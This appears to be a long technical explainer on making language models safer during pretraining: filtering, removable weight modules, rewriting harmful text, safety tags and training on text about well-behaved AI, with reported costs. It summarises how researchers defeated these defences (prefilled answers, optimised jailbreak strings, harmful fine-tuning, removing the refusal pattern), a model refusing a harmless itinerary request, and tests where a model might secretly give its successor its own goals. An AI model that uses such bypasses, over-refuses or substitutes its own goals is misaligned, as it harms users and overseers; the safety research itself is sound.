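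Filtering a subject out of pretraining can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model pretrained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. It seems to recognise unfamiliar text, which is enough to refuse a whole subject. But it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and block questions about the other.

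### Reserving weights for dangerous knowledge

Both kinds of filter depend on good labels. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more of its useful knowledge.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, handles mislabelled text better. The developer leaves the dangerous text in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, which the developer later deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version called selective gradient masking. It treats each piece of text according to its label:

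| Text | While the model reads it | When training adjusts the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All weights take part | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled safe | The reserved weights are off | Only the ordinary weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights can change |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Because the model was trained on safe text without them, it keeps most of its other abilities.

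The method works even when some labels are missing, because the reserved weights soon specialise in the dangerous subject, and unlabelled text on that subject then mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

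Researchers used selective gradient masking to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the knowledge, compared with 50 after RMU. It also took 350 steps when a strict filter had removed biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science from the training data, but that model knew less about the subjects neighbouring biology. Selective gradient masking made training about 5–6% less efficient, which would add $10–12 million to a $200 million training run.

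*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The models had 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing a module had almost the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and was harder to undo by fine-tuning than unlearning was. Alder's developer could pretrain a model once, then give the public a version without the virology module and a vaccine laboratory a version with it.

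Reserved weights also let a developer respond to new information after release. If Alder's cybersecurity module turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer could immediately switch it off in the hosted service. But the developer would have needed to choose cybersecurity as a reserved subject before pretraining, and people who had downloaded the complete model would still have the module.

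*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to bring this option to models that have already finished pretraining. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. The method adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them and then deletes them. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the deletion, because masking does not remove knowledge already in the original experts. The full method moved more of that knowledge, but it needed a further clean-up step to remove the rest. For a model like the existing Alder, the method is therefore another form of unlearning, and it needs to be tested against the same long fine-tuning attacks as earlier methods.

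### What developers report

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned removing harmful text from pretraining data. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., August 2025) found that no developer had described its method, how much text it removed or the measured effect on its model's abilities. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company removed a few websites or most of the virology in its data.

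Public experiments have used much smaller models than the ones people worry about. GLM-5.3, for example, has over 100 times as many parameters as the Deep Ignorance models. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that filtering held larger models back more, and Roland and colleagues found the same in models of up to 5 billion parameters, with little loss of the knowledge they wanted to keep.

Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. Experiments on models with a few billion parameters can't rule this out.

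### Does filtering harm useful science?

Many papers that could help someone build a biological weapon also help people develop vaccines. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored almost as well on general tests, but, as with RMU, such scores can stay high even when knowledge of related subjects like virology is seriously damaged.

Developers can reduce this loss with more precise filters. As with unlearning, they can also keep a complete model for vetted specialists. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing subject later without retraining from scratch. They think this would still be expensive for an attacker, though presumably not for a well-funded one. However, Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a subject can be less effective than including it in the pretraining data, which is one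 reason they prefer removable weights.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI and censorship, also raises a political objection, warning that a government or company could use the same tools to hide facts it dislikes. It could remove a historical event with a keyword list or a whole viewpoint with a classifier. Filtering a public dataset can also affect the models of other developers who don't know it was filtered. More precise filters would make this kind of censorship easier. Outsiders could check for it if developers published the categories and amounts of text they removed, but developers that remove dangerous material have a reason to keep the details private.

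### Can a model work out what it was never taught?

The objection that a model can infer what unlearning removed applies to filtering too. In an example from *UnUnlearning* (2024), a model that has never read instructions for building a bomb still has all the knowledge it needs to build one.

Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers filtered its training data, provides some evidence for this concern. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used 37 examples to train a simple tool to predict the virulence of influenza viruses from Evo 2's internal activity. The tool did 77% better than the same approach with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But Llama was trained on ordinary text, so it might do worse for many reasons. A comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2 would show more directly how much the filter achieved.

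The filtered language models in these experiments did not infer the missing knowledge. They scored near chance on several tests, despite being trained on plenty of related science. However, they were much less capable than today's leading models and had little ability to reason through a problem in steps. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help with a more capable model, because a model that has to work out a dangerous answer from basic facts would write out much more of its reasoning, giving a guard more to detect. This helps only if the model runs behind a guard.

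### Putting the missing knowledge back

A hostile user who has the model's weights can train it on the text that the developer removed. Rathi and Radford's filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one after this kind of training, so filtering delays such a user but doesn't stop them.

*DETER* (2026) tries to make an attacker do more fine-tuning than filtering alone would require. During pretraining, it uses the removed text to suppress learning about the subject. As with TAR, other researchers need to attack the method repeatedly before anyone relies on it.

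Filtering a successor's pretraining data, like hardening, does nothing about copies of the old Alder. A hostile user could ask the old model to write training text for the new one. Filtering would therefore make the most difference if the successor were much more capable and the old model contained too little knowledge of the missing subject to generate useful training text.

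## Does safe behaviour trained in from the start last longer?

In small models, safe behaviour learned during pretraining survives harmless fine-tuning better than safe behaviour added afterwards. In one experiment, after further training on school mathematics, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while a model whose pretraining had also taught safety complied with 8.4%. Deliberate retraining still removes this safe behaviour, and part of the benefit depends on how the operator runs the model. On one measure, developers got most of the effect by adding suitable text near the end of pretraining, for about 1% of the cost of starting again.

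### Why leaving text out is not enough

Filtering harmful text out of the training data seems to work better for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than for preventing harmful tendencies, such as helping with crimes. This may be because filtering also removes examples of people declining harmful requests.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained one model only on text that scored 0. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, five percentage points more than a model trained on all the text. They suggest that the model had not learned how to respond to harmful content because its training data contained none.

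A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, using models with 135 million parameters. The sentence "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as safe, because a patient might need to know it. A sentence that started from heart failure and named a drug that causes it counted as harmful, because it would tell a poisoner what to use. The researchers removed all the harmful sentences from pretraining, then taught the model to refuse questions about which drug causes a given harm.

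The filtered model refused direct requests. But when the researchers supplied the first word of an answer, the model named a correct drug up to 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. It could use facts in the reverse of the direction in which it had learned them. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

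### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

Developers can instead keep the harmful text and teach the model what it is. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 with conditional pretraining, which puts a tag in front of each passage to show how good or bad it is. Training then minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | c, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where c is the tag and the rest is the ordinary training loss. When people use the model, the operator puts the "good" tag in front of each answer.

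Suppose that in some context an insult comes next 20% of the time in text tagged "bad" and 1% of the time in text tagged "good", and that 5% of the text is bad. An ordinary model, trained without the tags, learns the average, about 2%. A conditional model, trained with them, gives the insult a 1% probability when it is given the "good" tag, although it was trained on the same text. Maini and colleagues report that this kind of training made models of around 100 million parameters less toxic than fine-tuning did. Its weakness is that whoever runs the model chooses the tag, and could choose "bad".

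Maini and colleagues went further and changed the text itself. They used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite moderately harmful pages as explanations, in 12 styles that ranged from podcasts to classroom lectures. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. One of their examples is a page about a lynching:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| A web page shows a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The caption describes the victims' bodies and adds: "Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in the U.S." Then come website phrases about signing in and commenting. | A child asks a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent says that lynchings are "a very painful part of our history", and explains that they often had to do with racism. |

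The new version explains why the picture matters, which the original didn't. Its opening drops the town, the date and the number of victims, although the method is meant to preserve facts.

The researchers turned the most harmful pages (scores 4 and 5) into conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote those conversations as articles with a moral lesson.

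Finally, they added a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, amounting to about 5% of its length. A model that has learned this pattern should give the tag a probability of about 5% when it rates a passage as almost certainly unsafe, and about 0.5% when it rates the chance as one in ten. A procedure called SafeBeam has the model generate several possible continuations at once and, at each step, uses these predictions to discard the half most likely to lead to the tag.

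### What survived harmless fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same kind of safety training afterwards. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. They measured the attack success rates below after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
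| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful passages rewritten | 33.6% |
| Rewritten passages and refusals | 25.1% |
| Rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these with warning tags, using SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Before the training on mathematics, all the models refused nearly everything, so an ordinary test at release would have missed these differences. For the insurance firm that fine-tunes Alder on claims records, the 18.8-point difference between the first and fifth rows is the most useful, because it comes from the weights alone. To get the rest of the improvement, the firm would also have to run SafeBeam, which a hostile user would leave out.

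The most direct test of early against late training used the warning tags. The attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, and about 8% when they introduced them during pretraining.

### Outsiders test the same models

The complete model, SafeLM, did much worse when other researchers attacked it. Li and colleagues supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. SafeLM gave a harmful answer 60.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 64.2% for Li and colleagues' own conventionally trained model of the same size. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both models gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Even with SafeBeam, the fine-tuned SafeLM did so more than 60% of the time.

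*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also tested SafeLM, along with an ordinary Qwen model and a Llama model designed to break when someone fine-tunes it maliciously. It used two attacks that require no training. One combined malicious standing instructions with the opening of a harmful answer, and the other removed the internal pattern behind refusals. Harmful responses rose substantially, so pretraining on refusals doesn't protect a model against someone who can edit its internal activity.

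O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*, different from SafeLM, was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. Their result supports the case for rewriting text instead of deleting it, but doesn't show how well the rewriting works. Circuit breaking, which developers add after pretraining, protected both the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart.

Results on over-refusal also differ. Maini and colleagues found no increase when they tested harmless requests that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues used 300 everyday requests and judged 88.7% of SafeLM's responses helpful, compared with 93.7% for their conventional model. SafeLM declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. It also scored about half as high as the conventional model on following precise instructions,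 although it was trained on six times as much text.

### Training a model to check itself

Li and colleagues treat pretraining data differently. They split each document into segments of up to 100 words and use a small classifier to add a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after each one. The text ends after an "unsafe" label. The model learns to label each segment it writes and to stop if the label is "unsafe". Later training uses the same format.

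The table shows how often each of four versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer. In the last two tests, an automated search added a string of characters to the request to make the model comply.

| Attack | No verdicts | Pretraining only | Later training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 64.2% | 65.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Optimised string, DirectHarm4 requests | 21.2% | 22.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
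| Optimised string, AdvBench requests | 35.7% | 60.2% | 7.4% | 1.6% |

Before any later training, verdicts in pretraining lowered the attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9% on a simpler test, in which the model continued the start of a harmful text. But they gave no protection against the attacks in the table until later training taught the model to apply them in conversation. Later training alone achieved most of the improvement, which helps developers that can't afford to repeat pretraining. The early verdicts helped more when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, because a model that had learned the habit only in later training soon lost it.

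Even that advantage depended on the provider controlling the fine-tuning. The researchers mixed about 30 of the model's original training examples into the attacker's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. These measures cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 0% after harmless fine-tuning and from 79.5% to 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Alder's developer could guarantee both measures only on its own servers.

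### Text about well-behaved AI systems

A model can also learn from pretraining what to expect of an AI system. The web contains many stories about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model answering as "an AI assistant" may draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether other text could change this.

Researchers generated millions of documents, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In some, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the option its developers would want, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative. These documents made up about 1% of the pretraining data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A second model's data included documents in which the AI chose badly, and a third model's data had most text about AI removed.

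In each test scenario, the model chose between two actions. For example, a model designing its successor could give it the developer's goals or secretly substitute its own. The researchers had written training documents about the scenarios based on articles, but not about those based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after later training |
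|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the effect carried over to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. In the third row, the model trained on more text about bad AI unexpectedly ended up better than the ordinary one after later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, which fits the finding that training only on safe text left a model less safe.

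These figures are for multiple-choice answers, not attack success rates, and a model that chooses the right answer may still act differently when it has tools and a task. Some untreated models also did well. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size but greater ability, chose the bad action 15% of the time, close to the treated model's 13%. Ordinary training of a stronger model may therefore achieve much the same score.

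The treated model kept its low score after harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. But the ordinary model's score hardly changed either, so the experiment doesn't show that the early training made good behaviour harder to erase. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the treated model was not consistently better than the others.

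The kind of text made a large difference. Inserting loyal AI companions into old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* worked much less well than using documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suggest that too much of a story is plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply a lesson from an everyday story to a high-stakes decision.

O'Brien and colleagues had less success with invented documents. They also trained the models from *Safety Pretraining* on answers that agreed to harmful requests but were too incompetent to be useful, which gave little protection against jailbreaks. They suspect that their false biology papers failed because they rewrote each one separately, so the errors were not consistent from paper to paper. Tice and colleagues used about 2,800 documents for each scenario, all with the same lesson.

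### When should the safety data arrive?

If safety data had to be present from the start of pretraining, existing models could never benefit from it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing with the methods behind SafeLM. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced this data, they trained the models only on text that the filter rated as safe.

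With ordinary text generation, the models that started getting safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training was usually better, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant. Starting early also made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity.

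Timing had little effect on general ability. Average scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the earliest start scored highest. But a model that starts on safety data earlier also trains on more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too.

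Tice and colleagues tried adding their documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, only in its last 9%, or in one billion extra tokens at the very end.

| When the documents arrived | Added documents | Bad choices before later training | Bad choices after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | 9% | 13% |
| Last 9% of pretraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Extra training at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |

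The last option did almost as well as the first with less than a tenth of the added text. The middle row doesn't fit a simple trend. The researchers could afford only one pretraining run for each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance. All three treated models lost a little general ability: their average score across seven tests was two to four points lower.

This late training is a middle course between patching a model and replacing it. Developers usually keep a copy of the model from the end of pretraining, before it was trained to hold a conversation. Alder's developer could train that copy on the new documents and then repeat the later stages. The result would be a new version of Alder that keeps most of the old training. Nobody in these studies attacked such a model with harmful requests after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether refusals added this late would last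 as well as SafeLM's did.

### The cost of replacing a model

Safety data costs little compared with the training run that uses it. Li and colleagues needed about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens. At the same rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 480,000 GPU-hours, or about $840,000 at the $1.75 per hour that Tice and colleagues assume. Rewriting text costs more than labelling it, but only the harmful part needs rewriting.

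The larger expense is repeating the training. A complete run for one of Tice's models took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000, which is why researchers can try several versions. If Alder cost $200 million to train and the cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens, the options look roughly like this:

| What the developer repeats | Share of training | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | $200 million |
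| The last 40% of pretraining, from a saved copy | 40% | $80 million |
| The last 9% of pretraining | 9% | $18 million |
| A short extra stage, then later training | 1% | $2 million |

The last two figures are probably too low for a commercial model, whose later training is much longer than in these experiments. The second option also assumes that the early training data was as clean as in the timing study, which is unlikely for a model that nobody planned to treat this way. Patching the model with ordinary fine-tuning would take far less training than any of these options.

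Replacing a model also takes much longer than retraining a guard or rolling back an update, because the developer has to prepare the data, repeat the training and test the new model. A developer replacing Alder would therefore still need a guard or a patch to protect users in the meantime.

Users then have to move to the successor. The developer can switch everyone on its own servers, though some will complain, as GPT-4o's users did. Companies that have built on the old model have to retest their software, and the insurance firm has to repeat its fine-tuning. The firm can't use a weight patch instead if the developer trained the successor from scratch. If the developer only added a short stage of training, the old and new weights would still be related, so a patch might work, but these studies didn't test it.

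People who run downloaded copies of the old Alder will switch to a successor only if they see a reason to. Better performance at their work would be a reason, but most of them have little reason to switch for safety alone. Releasing a successor leaves every remaining copy of the old Alder unchanged.
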